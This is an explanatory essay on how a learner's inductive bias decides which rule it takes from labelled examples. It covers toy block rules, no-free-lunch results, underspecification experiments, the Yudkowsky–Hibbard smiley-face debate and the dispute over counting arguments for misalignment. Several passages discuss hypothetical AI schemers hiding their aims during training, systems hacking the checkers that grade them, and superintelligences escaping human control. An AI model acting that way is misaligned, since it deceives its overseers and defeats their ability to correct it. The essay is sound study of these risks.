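# How a learner's inductive bias decides what was meant when intent is taught by examples

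## How a learner gets from examples to a rule

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well. The term comes from machine learning, in which a program works out what to do from examples instead of following steps a programmer wrote. To catch fraud, for example, a bank's staff usually mark thousands of past payments as honest or fraudulent instead of trying to define fraud, and a learning algorithm looks for a rule that reproduces the marks. People now convey much of what they want from AI systems in the same way, through examples of good and bad behaviour. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, so the algorithm's bias decides which one the system learns.

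A rule (usually called a "concept" in the older literature) gives an answer for every possible case, including cases nobody has looked at. A training example is one case together with its right answer, or label. Generalization is the step from labelled cases to answers about new ones. It is the hard part of learning, since a learner can reproduce the labels it was given just by storing them.

### Eight blocks and 256 rules

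Suppose toy blocks vary in color (red or blue), shape (ball or cube) and size (large or small), which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of block. A rule accepts or rejects each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. These include "accept everything", "accept the red ones" and lists of kinds with no pattern.

A teacher labels five of eight kinds of object, which differ in size, colour and shape. The large and small red balls are in; the small blue ball and the large and small blue cubes are out. The small red cube, the large red cube and the large blue ball are unlabelled, and each could be in or out, so 2³ = 8 rules fit the labels. Most people would guess that the teacher means "red", but "red balls" and six other rules fit too.

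Suppose the learner gives all 256 rules equal weight. It eliminates the 248 that contradict a label. Of the remaining eight, four accept the small red cube and four reject it. The split is even because no label covers that block, so each remaining rule can be paired with another that differs from it only there. The same is true of the other two unlabelled blocks, and it would be true whichever way the teacher had labelled the first five. Further labels don't help with the blocks that are still unlabelled. After seven labels, two rules are left, and they disagree about the eighth block, so the learner stays at 50% on each block until it has seen that block's label.

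In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew the general conclusion that a program choosing rules only by their fit with the examples has no basis for any answer about a new case, and does no better than a lookup table. Mitchell called any other basis for choosing a rule a "bias". The term is not a criticism, since a learner cannot generalize without a bias.

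A prior expresses an inductive bias by giving each rule a probability before the learner sees any examples. The learner above gave every rule a prior of 1/256. A learner that favors shorter rules could instead word each rule as briefly as possible using "and", "or" and the attributes, then count how many times the rule mentions an attribute ("small" and "large" each count as one mention). A rule with k mentions gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᵏ, so each additional mention halves the weight. As long as the labels contain no mistakes, the learner updates the prior by deleting every rule that contradicts an example. The probability that a new block is in then equals the total weight of the remaining rules that accept it, divided by the total weight of all the remaining rules.

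| Rule that fits all five labels | Mentions | Weight | Small red cube | Large red cube | Large blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 16 | in | in | out |
| red and ball | 2 | 8 | out | out | out |
| red and (ball or small) | 3 | 4 | in | out | out |
| red and (ball or large) | 3 | 4 | out | in | out |
| ball and (red or large) | 3 | 4 | out | out | in |
| red or (ball and large) | 3 | 4 | in | in | in |
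| (large and ball) or (small and red) | 4 | 2 | in | out | in |
| (red and ball) or (large and (red or ball)) | 5 | 1 | out | in | in |

The weights add up to 43. The rules that accept the small red cube have weights 16 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 26, so the learner gives it a probability of 26/43, or 60%. The large red cube gets 25/43, or 58%, and the large blue ball gets 11/43, or 26%. If each mention divides a rule's weight by ten instead of two, the three figures become 89%, 89% and 2%. The five labels are the same in every version. They only eliminate rules, so the learner's confidence in each prediction comes entirely from the prior weights of the rules that remain.

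If the teacher meant "red", then "red" is the intended rule and "red and ball" is a rival rule, which fits the same examples but gives different answers for some other objects. The two red cubes are distinguishing examples because the two rules give different answers for them. A label on either cube would eliminate one of the rules.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Whether the learner that favours short rules does better than the one stuck at 50% depends on which rules teachers tend to have in mind. If it commits to the likelier answer each time, it accepts both red cubes and rejects the large blue ball. That gets all three right if the teacher means "red" and all three wrong if the teacher means "ball and (red or large)". Across the eight surviving rules, it makes no mistakes under one, one mistake under three, two under another three, and three under the last. It averages one and a half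 mistakes in three answers, the same as tossing a coin. A learner that always gives the opposite answers has the same distribution of mistakes.

David Wolpert proved the general version in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), which compares algorithms by their errors on cases outside the training set. Averaged uniformly over all possible target rules, any two algorithms perform equally well, at least when every wrong answer counts as equally bad. For example, cross-validation, a standard way to choose between algorithms, holds back part of the data and keeps whichever algorithm does best on it. On the uniform average, it performs the same as anti-cross-validation, which keeps whichever does worst.

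A second theorem, which does not rely on an average, is that for every learner there is some task on which it probably does badly while another learner does perfectly (summarized in Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*).

Wolpert's version gives every labelling equal weight. This is the first prior from the block example, applied to the world instead of the learner, and in such a world past labels carry no information about the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, therefore treat the uniform average as tantamount to assuming that learning is impossible, and they see no reason to accept that assumption. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, disclaims any belief in a uniform world and calls the distribution a tool for proving things about non-uniform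 ones. The usual objection is that real problems are not uniform, but Wolpert fairly replies that this alone doesn't show which algorithm suits them. To show that, someone has to argue that the real distribution matches a particular algorithm's bias. Goldblum and colleagues try to do so, on the ground that real datasets are far more compressible than random ones and that neural networks are also biased towards compressibility.

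The weaker claim, that no learner working from data alone does well in every situation where some learner does well, still holds despite the dispute. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms use more than data, because the user also gives them a model, which is a chosen family of candidate rules. This model makes the bias an explicit input, and the algorithm's guarantee is relative to it.

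The best-known attempt at a universal learner is the prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which is based on computability. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, argues that it does not escape the difficulty, because no predictor that a computer can run will eventually learn every computable pattern. For any such predictor, a computer can generate a sequence of zeros and ones by calculating the predictor's forecast at each step and then writing down a digit to which the forecast gave no more than even odds. The predictor never learns to predict this sequence, even though the sequence is computable.

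### Excluding rules and ranking them

One way to bias the block learner is to leave rules out. If it can consider only "red", "blue", "ball", "cube", "large" and "small", three of the teacher's labels (both red balls in, the small blue ball out) are enough to single out "red". But if the teacher means "red and ball" and rejects the large red cube, the learner has no rule left. With the halving prior, which leaves no rules out, the same rejection eliminates "red" and raises the probability of "red and ball" from 19% to 44%, making it the most probable remaining rule.

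Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the first kind a restriction bias and the second a soft inductive bias, and argues for the second. Wilson's running example fits a curve to points with a polynomial, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, up to some high power. A restriction bias would cap the power at, say, two. A soft bias keeps all the powers but minimizes

misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1,

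so that each higher power costs more to use. If the points lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, since the higher terms add cost and gain nothing. If the points bend, the curve bends with them. In Wilson's tests a penalized polynomial of order 15 did as well as or better than both an order-2 polynomial and an unpenalized order-15 one, on small and large samples alike.

More data can't fix a bad restriction on the rules a learner considers. AISafety.info, which writes introductions to AI safety, gives the example of someone who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the dots with straight lines and extends the outermost lines forever. The result is decent between the dots, but beyond them it falls without end, while real energy goes up and down. Adding more dots won't make the extended lines follow that cycle, because they will still be straight.

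### When several rules pass the test

Engineers cannot list every rule that fits a real system's training examples, so they hold back some labelled cases and measure how often the trained model gets them right. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on such a test. In that situation, the training data support several rules equally well. The held-back cases come from the same source as the training cases, so they may contain few or no examples that distinguish between these rules. The model may then fail under distribution shift, a difference between the cases seen in training and those met in use. For example, a block sorter trained on shipments without red cubes can work well on similar shipments but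 sort red cubes incorrectly.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure. One classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The ink predicted the labels in the training data, so the best-scoring model had to use it. When a task is underspecified, a model that follows the intended rule scores as well as its rivals, but the test scores don't show which model follows it.

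More data of the same kind doesn't settle which rule a learner adopts. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small language model on strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings follow two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. When given openings like "abaa", which already break the second rule, the model still balanced the counts 43.7% of the time. The researchers then used an extra training signal to push two more models in opposite directions. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their results on the rule-breaking openings differed widely.

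### Where a neural network's bias comes from

A neural network's rule depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training starts from random weights and shifts them a little at a time toward lower error on the examples. Nobody writes out a prior over rules for the network, but as Wilson notes, a prior over weights implies a prior over the functions those weights compute. In practice the bias comes from several sources, and researchers mostly learn about it by changing one of them and observing what the network does.

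Architecture, the way the network is wired, is the most obvious source of inductive bias. The convolutional networks used for images apply the same small set of weights at every position, which forces them to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. An architecture can also favour a rule without enforcing it, and this can be just as decisive. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of parentheses. The training data fitted both a counting rule (as many opening as closing parentheses) and a nesting rule (parentheses properly nested). All the models learned the training task almost perfectly. On strings where the rules disagree, 61 of the 90 one-layer models always followed the counting rule, and none learned nesting. Only 2% of the two-layer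 models leaned toward counting. The LSTM, an older architecture that reads a string one symbol at a time, leaned toward nesting in every run. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, favoured counting in one- and three-layer models but nesting in two-layer ones, so it is hard to say which rule is the "simple" one.

**Initial weights** matter too. In the same experiment, changing only the random starting weights could move a model's score on the disputed strings by more than 90 percentage points. How long this influence lasts depends on the rest of the training setup. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the scale of the starting weights in an image classifier. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, every version fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%. The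 spread was between 4 and 5 points with three newer optimizers, and it vanished with a well-tuned version of plain gradient descent.

**The optimizer** is the procedure that turns errors into changes of weights, and it affects what a network learns as well as how fast. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another. Networks trained with an optimizer called Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with two common alternatives, and represented what they had learned in fewer dimensions. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial time series, reports the case closest to the block example, in which the optimizer determined which function was learned even though the test errors were too close to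 tell apart.

**The order of the data** can have the same effect. Changing only the shuffle affected the parenthesis models about as much as changing the starting weights did. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports a much more extreme case in arithmetic modulo 9973. Two fixed orderings of the examples led to 99.5% accuracy on new problems, after 487 and 659 passes through the data. With the same examples freshly shuffled, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes. This is a toy task, and a fixed order is unusual in practice.

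Most current systems go through **pretraining** on a very large, general body of data before fine-tuning on a smaller set for a particular purpose. Examples of what someone wants often come only during fine-tuning, so everything the model learned in pretraining acts as bias. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small Transformers on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities. The models differed only in starting weights and data order, and their final pretraining losses fell within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The median model scored 89% on new problems of that kind. Scores on problems that mixed the two regions ranged from 7% to 50%, and models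 that scored low on these had often done as well on the single-region problems as models that scored high.

The difference lay in how the models represented the cities internally. Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy the internal representation of a good one, and after fine-tuning, the two models' scores on mixed problems rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to copy the good model's outputs instead left them at about 7%.

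## The argument that nothing in the examples makes the learner's bias match the intent

In the block example, the learner's guesses about red cubes came from its prior, and they were right only if the teacher happened to mean "red". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that nothing in the examples makes the learner's prior match the teacher's intent. He developed the argument in a dispute with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, over how to give good values to a machine much more intelligent than people.

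### Happiness from faces and voices

Hibbard (2001) proposed in *Super-intelligent Machines* that such machines should love all humans. He argued that laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots would not be enough, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes. Hibbard wanted machines to learn their behaviour from rewards instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result into more powerful machines as a fixed source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. Hibbard saw some dangers in this, such as the possibility that rewarding a machine for average happiness might encourage behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people.

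In a draft book chapter circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky raised a different worry. A network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. A superintelligence rewarded by this network might then fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) objected that this scenario assumed a poor implementation. Hibbard argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, which tiny pictures would not fool. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) went further and called the scenario contradictory, since it needs a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

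Yudkowsky (2006), in an email under the same heading, answered that telling two things apart is different from putting them in different classes. A program can tell two images apart just by checking whether their pixels are the same. But a block learner that has adopted "red" can tell a red ball from a red cube, and it accepts both. A superintelligence could likewise know exactly how a molecular smiley differs from a face and still count both as smiles. The outcome is therefore not contradictory, though that doesn't make it likely.

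Hibbard gave a better reply in a further email three days later. Hibbard (2006) pointed out that people constantly depend on agreeing about how to classify things, and that they agree well enough to understand each other. Hibbard believed that human brains learn from rewards, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people should therefore come to share their classifications.

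Hibbard eventually withdrew the proposal in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), but for a different reason. He argued that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. Yudkowsky had raised a similar problem, that a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile might wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Both problems come from choosing the wrong thing to teach, whereas the argument about bias applies even if the teacher has chosen well.

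### Two ways to classify a smiley face

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky turned the answer to Hibbard into a general point about learning. He retells a story, possibly a legend, about US Army researchers who wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They had 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified all the remaining photos correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests, however, the network did no better than chance. The tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Testing on the held-back photos could not have exposed this, because none of them showed tanks on a sunny day or trees alone on a cloudy one.

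The essay then counts the rules such a learner has to choose from. Eight kinds of block allowed 256 rules. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A rule includes or excludes each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) rules. Each label halves the number of rules that still fit. After a million labels, 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000) rules are left, and a learner with no bias would need a label on every possible image to narrow them to one rule.

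These numbers make the problem look worse than it is, because a rival rule matters only if it goes wrong on a case the system will actually meet. Nearly all of the possible images look like television static, and a rule that goes wrong only on static does no harm.

In Yudkowsky's example, a system is trained on three smiles, labelled in, and eight other things (frowns, cats, boats and cars), labelled out. It later becomes a superintelligence and encounters eleven new things: a smile, two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. It could accept only the smile, or the smile and both smiley faces. The training labels are consistent with either classification, and with all 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways of sorting the eleven. The system's method of induction determines which one it adopts, but the correct one depends on what the teacher wants.

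Yudkowsky adds that the labels reflect only the considerations that influenced the teacher while labelling. His example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged woman whose feeding tube was removed in 2005 after her family fought over it in court. Suppose a teacher labels pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. Nobody at that time could keep a body alive for years after most of the mind had gone, so the teacher never has to consider whether keeping such a body alive matters. The labels would be the same whatever the teacher thought about this, so no learner could recover the teacher's view from them.

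### The argument step by step

1. Any finite set of labelled examples fits many rules, and these rules disagree about other cases.
2. The labels eliminate rules but do not rank the ones that remain.
3. The learner's inductive bias therefore settles which of the remaining rules it adopts.
4. Which of them is the intended rule depends on what the teacher wants, including wants that had no effect on the labels.
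5. Being a good learner does not by itself give a system a bias that matches those wants.
6. So the examples alone do not fix what the teacher meant, and any match has to come from somewhere else.

Step 1 follows from counting the rules, as long as the learner considers every rule and some cases stay unlabelled. A restriction bias can make it false, as it did for the learner that considered only six one-word rules, but then the examples leave a single rule only because the restriction excluded the others that fit them.

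Step 2 needs amending, because the teacher's choice of examples can also be informative. Suppose a teacher shows only blocks that the rule accepts, picks them at random, and shows a ball three times in a row. If the rule is "red", half of the accepted blocks are balls, so the chance of three balls is 1/8. If the rule is "red and ball", three balls are certain. The examples therefore favour "red and ball" by eight to one, although both rules fit. But the learner can use this only if it assumes that the teacher picks at random, since a teacher who picks the nearest block might show the same three balls. That assumption is part of the learner's bias, so step 3 still holds.

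Step 3 is otherwise close to a definition. Yudkowsky illustrates it by reversing the tank story. A researcher who wanted a weather detector could use the same photos and labels with a slightly different algorithm, and be dismayed to get a tank detector. Something similar happened in practice with Li and colleagues' parenthesis models, which moved away from the counting rule when a layer was added, though the training data stayed the same. Yudkowsky overstates the point in one of the emails by claiming that a network the size of a planet would have failed on the tank photos in the same way. A bigger network is a different learner and might well have favoured tanks, though its size doesn't guarantee that.

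Of the two examples behind step 4, the molecular smiley face is better than the Schiavo case. Anyone shown a molecular smiley face will know at once that they don't want a galaxy full of them. In the Schiavo case, people who knew the facts disagreed bitterly, so a teacher may have no settled answer for the learner to miss. In that case the intended rule has a gap, and the teacher would presumably want the system to fill it as the teacher would after thinking it over. The claim is also about particular labels, and books in which people argue about death could contain considerations that the Greek pictures lack.

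Hibbard's point about human agreement is an objection to step 5. People agree about most classifications, but they also have similar brains and bodies and grow up among other people. Learners who share a bias would agree even if other classifications were also sensible, so their agreement is weak evidence about how a machine with a different bias would classify things. Evidence that very different learners arrive at human categories would be more relevant, but whether language models' grasp of words like "smile" counts as such evidence is disputed. Even with such evidence, a machine could learn to predict how people classify things while still getting its rewards from a cruder recognizer that engineers had built in earlier.

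Step 6 follows, but it is a modest conclusion. The five block labels did not single out "red" either, yet the learner that favoured short rules could still have been right. Yudkowsky's essay likewise says that the learner's bias *may* not match what the user has in mind. Showing that a mismatch is probable would take a further premise about which biases learners actually have, and the six steps do not include one.

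### Teaching the bias by examples

An obvious response is to teach the learner how to generalize, again by example. Hibbard had proposed something like this in 2004, and Hibbard's first email describes the design. One set of processes learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognizes agree with it. A second set learns how to behave, and is rewarded for happiness as the first set recognizes it. The definition of happiness can then keep improving.

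Yudkowsky replied that the system still has to choose between rules, now for classifying agreement. It might count tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as people agreeing, just as it might count tiny smileys as people smiling.

In the blocks example, suppose the teacher now gives whole lessons, each consisting of a few labelled blocks followed by the right answers for all the others. The learner has to work out the teacher's method, meaning how the teacher's labels extend to the unlabelled blocks in every possible lesson. Each of the eight blocks can start out labelled in, labelled out or unlabelled, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible sets of labels. Each block is unlabelled in 3⁷ = 2,187 of them. A method assigns "in" or "out" to each of these 8 × 2,187 = 17,496 blanks, so there are 2^17,496 possible methods, compared with 256 rules.

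The earlier lesson with five labels, where the answer was "red", fills three of those blanks. A learner that weights all the methods equally learns nothing from it about any other lesson, just as the earlier learner stayed at 50% on every new block. To benefit from lessons, it has to prefer methods that treat different lessons alike, and it has to decide what counts as alike. After lessons whose answers were "red", "blue" and "red" again, it could conclude that the teacher likes short rules or that the teacher likes colours. A lesson about balls would separate those two conclusions, but the same problem would come up with other conclusions.

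The regress stops at whatever bias the learner has before its first lesson. In a neural network, this bias comes from sources such as the architecture and the optimizer. Examples therefore can't supply all of a learner's bias, but they might supply most of it. Given plenty of varied lessons, a weak preference for treating lessons alike could be enough to learn much more specific preferences. The regress doesn't establish Yudkowsky's 2008 conclusion that a solution has to lie entirely outside both learning from human-labelled data and written definitions.

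### From "may not match" to "will not match"

Some writers on AI risk defend a stronger conclusion, that training will probably produce a system with unintended goals. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, argue this about AI systems able to carry out scientific projects on the scale of curing cancer. They describe a "counting argument" as one that starts from the many goals consistent with an AI's behaviour in training and concludes that we should not expect the specific goal we want. They make an argument of this kind, but also try to explain where the other goals come from.

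One source of mismatch is false belief. Suppose a system learning to solve puzzles could cheat by hacking the program that checks its solutions, and trainers penalize hacking whenever they catch it. The system may come to value honest solutions, or it may come to believe, wrongly, that hacking doesn't work. It behaves the same way in training in both cases, until it discovers that the belief is false. Another source is a constraint separate from the goal. A system penalized for theft might learn to make money legally, or it might learn to make money while a separate mechanism blocks certain actions that look like stealing. In the second case, it could later hire someone else to steal. A system trained to run a factory might also come to value power over employees for its own sake, because that power helped it run the factory.

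Barnett and Gillen conclude that the intended goals are a small subset of the goals that systems pursue after this sort of training, and that training is "exceedingly unlikely" to hit them. They add that a single failure of any kind is enough for training to miss them. Their stories show that a goal can pass training in several ways, but not how likely each way is. A long list of possible failures makes failure probable only if some of them are fairly likely. They concede in a footnote that how easily a system learns the right goal depends on how strongly the inductive bias favours it.

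*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, brought related arguments to a wide audience. Its central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people will, by default, lose control of superhuman AI. An analogy that circulated in discussion of the book uses a teal shape for what developers ask of a system in training and a black shape for the system they get. A great many black shapes satisfy the same teal one, and most of them look nothing like what the developers had in mind.

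*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, makes a more specific argument by naming one rival to the intended rule. It says a chatbot's training data fit "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" equally well, and that current systems are in practice learning the second. That last claim is about which rule training favours, so it doesn't depend on how many other rules fit the data.

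### Counts and weights

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against the general form of the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), published on the AI Optimists blog. They were responding directly to an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training to hide other aims. Carlsmith reasoned that many different aims would give a system a reason to do this, so there are "more" possible schemers than systems that simply have the right goal.

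Belrose and Pope reply with a parody about a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100,000,000 possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100,000,000 functions from pairs to sums. Among the functions that fit all 992 examples, the share that gets even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Such networks do learn to generalize, although by the counting argument they would almost certainly fail on new problems.

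Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the training objective that rewarded errors on held-back data. The resulting "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Their weights were often close to those of networks that generalize well, yet ordinary training finds a good solution instead of these bad ones.

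Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how someone divides up the outcomes. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a later post, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The question has no answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord. The chance is 1/3 if you pick two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint.

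A commenter on that post replied that this doesn't save the optimists' case, because friendly goals are rare under almost any weighting of the possibilities unless someone builds very specific information into it. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The author suggested that most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet evolution keeps producing legs. Training also builds specific information into the weighting, but neither side can show by counting whether it is the right information.

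The parody succeeds against an argument that counts all functions equally, but it shows less than Belrose and Pope want. They write that deep learning is strongly biased toward generalizing the way people want, since otherwise it would not be economically useful. But a system can be useful when people mostly give it familiar cases, such as new addition problems that resemble the ones in training. The language models that Reizinger and colleagues trained had equally good test scores but behaved differently on strings that broke one of the rules. Good results on ordinary tests rule out the erratic functions that make up most of the count, but not a rival rule that gives the same answers on ordinary cases.

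Carlsmith also argues, in a "hazy" version, that because there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope apply the same parody to this version, though its claim is much weaker. It seems a fair reason not to dismiss the possibility, but it can't support a prediction that most trained systems will be schemers.

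Other defenders count settings of a network's weights instead of functions. This is an improvement because many settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Training also starts from random weights drawn in a known way, so there is at least a sampling process. But on this count the network is biased toward functions with many settings, so the argument becomes a claim about inductive bias, which experiments can test.

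### Regular and chaotic training

The blogger Zack M. Davis agrees that superintelligence is dangerous but makes a similar objection to the coloured shapes analogy. Davis notes that all squares are rectangles, but this does not follow from the fact that squares and rectangles are all quadrilaterals. The shapes analogy could also be a bad argument for a true conclusion, because it treats every black shape that passes the test as equally likely. Davis thinks neural networks favour simple functions, so the contorted shapes hardly matter.

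This reflects a disagreement about how predictable training is. Davis distinguishes a "chaotic" world, where small accidents during training decide what sort of system comes out, from a "regular" one, where the outcome depends on the data and the architecture according to principles that researchers can learn in advance. Davis reads Yudkowsky and Soares as assuming a chaotic world, since their book suggests that repeating a training run might give an AI with different preferences.

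Davis cites two findings as evidence of regularity. Draxler and colleagues (2018) found that a continuous path of low error usually connects the networks from separate training runs, so the runs have not ended up isolated from one another. Moschella and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained on different data can form such similar internal representations that one network can use another's without extra training. Davis also points to the everyday success of current methods, in which developers train a model to predict human approval and then use its scores to adjust a language model. It would be hard to explain why this works at all if the result were as unconstrained as the black shapes.

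This is good evidence against the idea that training could produce almost anything. It is weaker evidence about how networks treat examples that distinguish two rules, because networks connected by a path of low error do well on the data used to measure the error but can still disagree on other inputs. Some of the parenthesis models, for example, treated the disputed strings differently when only their starting weights were changed.

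Regularity also wouldn't guarantee that the learner picks the intended rule. A defender of the shapes analogy replied to Davis that several *simple* functions can fit the same data, so the original problem remains after the complicated ones are ruled out. The block example shows this, since "red" and "red and ball" are both short. A learner that always takes the shortest rule is regular, but it would always misunderstand a teacher who meant "red and ball".

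Davis grants that a more careful counting argument might succeed, but thinks the real difficulty is that developers don't know which data would imply the behaviour they want. This problem calls for different work than a chaotic training process would. If training is regular, developers can run small experiments to see which rule a set of examples produces, then add examples that distinguish the intended rule from the rivals they have thought of. Molecular smiley faces, for instance, would be easy to add to a training set now because Yudkowsky thought of them.

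## The case that a bias toward simple functions favours the intended rule

Davis's reply to the coloured shapes relies on the claim that neural networks favour simple functions. The physicist Ard Louis's group at the University of Oxford has been measuring this bias since 2018. The group's results are the best support for the hope that examples can teach the intended rule.

On this view, the world is regular, so a few patterns cover many cases. People form rules by picking up on those patterns, so a rule that someone wants to teach can usually be stated briefly. Networks also favour regular functions over irregular ones. If all of this is right, a network that fits someone's examples will usually learn the rule they had in mind, because that rule is likely to be the simplest pattern in the examples. The block learner that preferred short rules did this when it gave "red" the largest weight.

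*How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* provides some direct evidence that people lean toward simplicity. Participants looked at scattered data and chose which of two shapes, such as a dot and a line, accounted for them. When the evidence was weak, they tended to choose the dot, the simpler shape, even for some data that lay closer to the line.

### From parameters to functions

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, mainly its weights. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the parameters to the function the network computes with that setting. Many settings give the same function, since a tiny change to one weight usually changes none of the network's yes-or-no answers. P(f) is the probability that randomly chosen parameters give the function f, and it depends on what share of the settings compute f.

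These shares can be very unequal even in the simplest network, the perceptron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "in" if the total is above zero. With two inputs, each 0 or 1, there are four possible cases. If the second weight is larger in size, the perceptron accepts three cases when both weights are positive, two when only the second is positive, one when only the first is positive, and none when both are negative. When positive and negative weights are equally likely, each of these outcomes has a probability of 1/4.

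Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, proved that the same pattern holds for any number of inputs. With seven inputs there are 128 cases, and the number that a random perceptron accepts is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127. Only one function accepts nothing, so its probability is 1/128. Seven functions accept exactly one case, so each has a probability of 1/896 on average. A huge number of functions accept exactly 64 cases, and a total probability of 1/128 is divided among them.

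This proof covers only lopsided functions, but a function such as "accept everything red" is also simple, even though it accepts half the cases. A more general argument uses description length. Anyone who knows a network's design and how its parameters are drawn could, in principle, work out the probability of every function. They could then assign each function a code, using shorter codes for more probable functions, as Morse code uses a single dot for E. A function with probability P(f) needs a code of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The network's design and the code together describe the function completely, and the design takes few bits to state, so any function with a high probability has a short description.

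Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, applied a bound of this kind to neural networks:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)−b)

Here K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces all of f's answers. No procedure can calculate this length in general, so researchers use an estimate, such as the length of the list of answers after standard compression. The constants a and b depend on the network and on the estimate, but not on f. Suppose a is 1 and two functions, with complexities of 20 and 60 bits, are both as probable as the bound allows. The ratio of their probabilities is 2^(−20−b) / 2^(−60−b) = 2⁴⁰, so the simpler function is about a trillion times more probable.

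The bound is only an upper limit. Mingard and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that it implies any bias in a network must be toward simplicity, but not that the network is biased at all. The rigorous proof also covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, not estimates of it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real networks behave this way.

### Functions with seven inputs

A Boolean function takes yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. The rules about toy blocks were Boolean functions with three inputs, for colour, shape and size. With seven inputs there are 128 possible combinations of inputs, and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

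Valle Pérez and colleagues used a small network with seven inputs, two layers of 40 units and one output, which can compute almost all of these functions. They set its parameters at random and recorded its answers to all 128 cases. They repeated this between ten million and ten billion times for different ways of drawing the parameters.

Some functions came up again and again in the ten billion draws. If every function were equally probable, almost certainly none would have repeated. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common function is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Under the fitted law, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and the probabilities of all the functions span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that span is extrapolation, because a sample of ten billion directly covers only about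 ten orders of magnitude.

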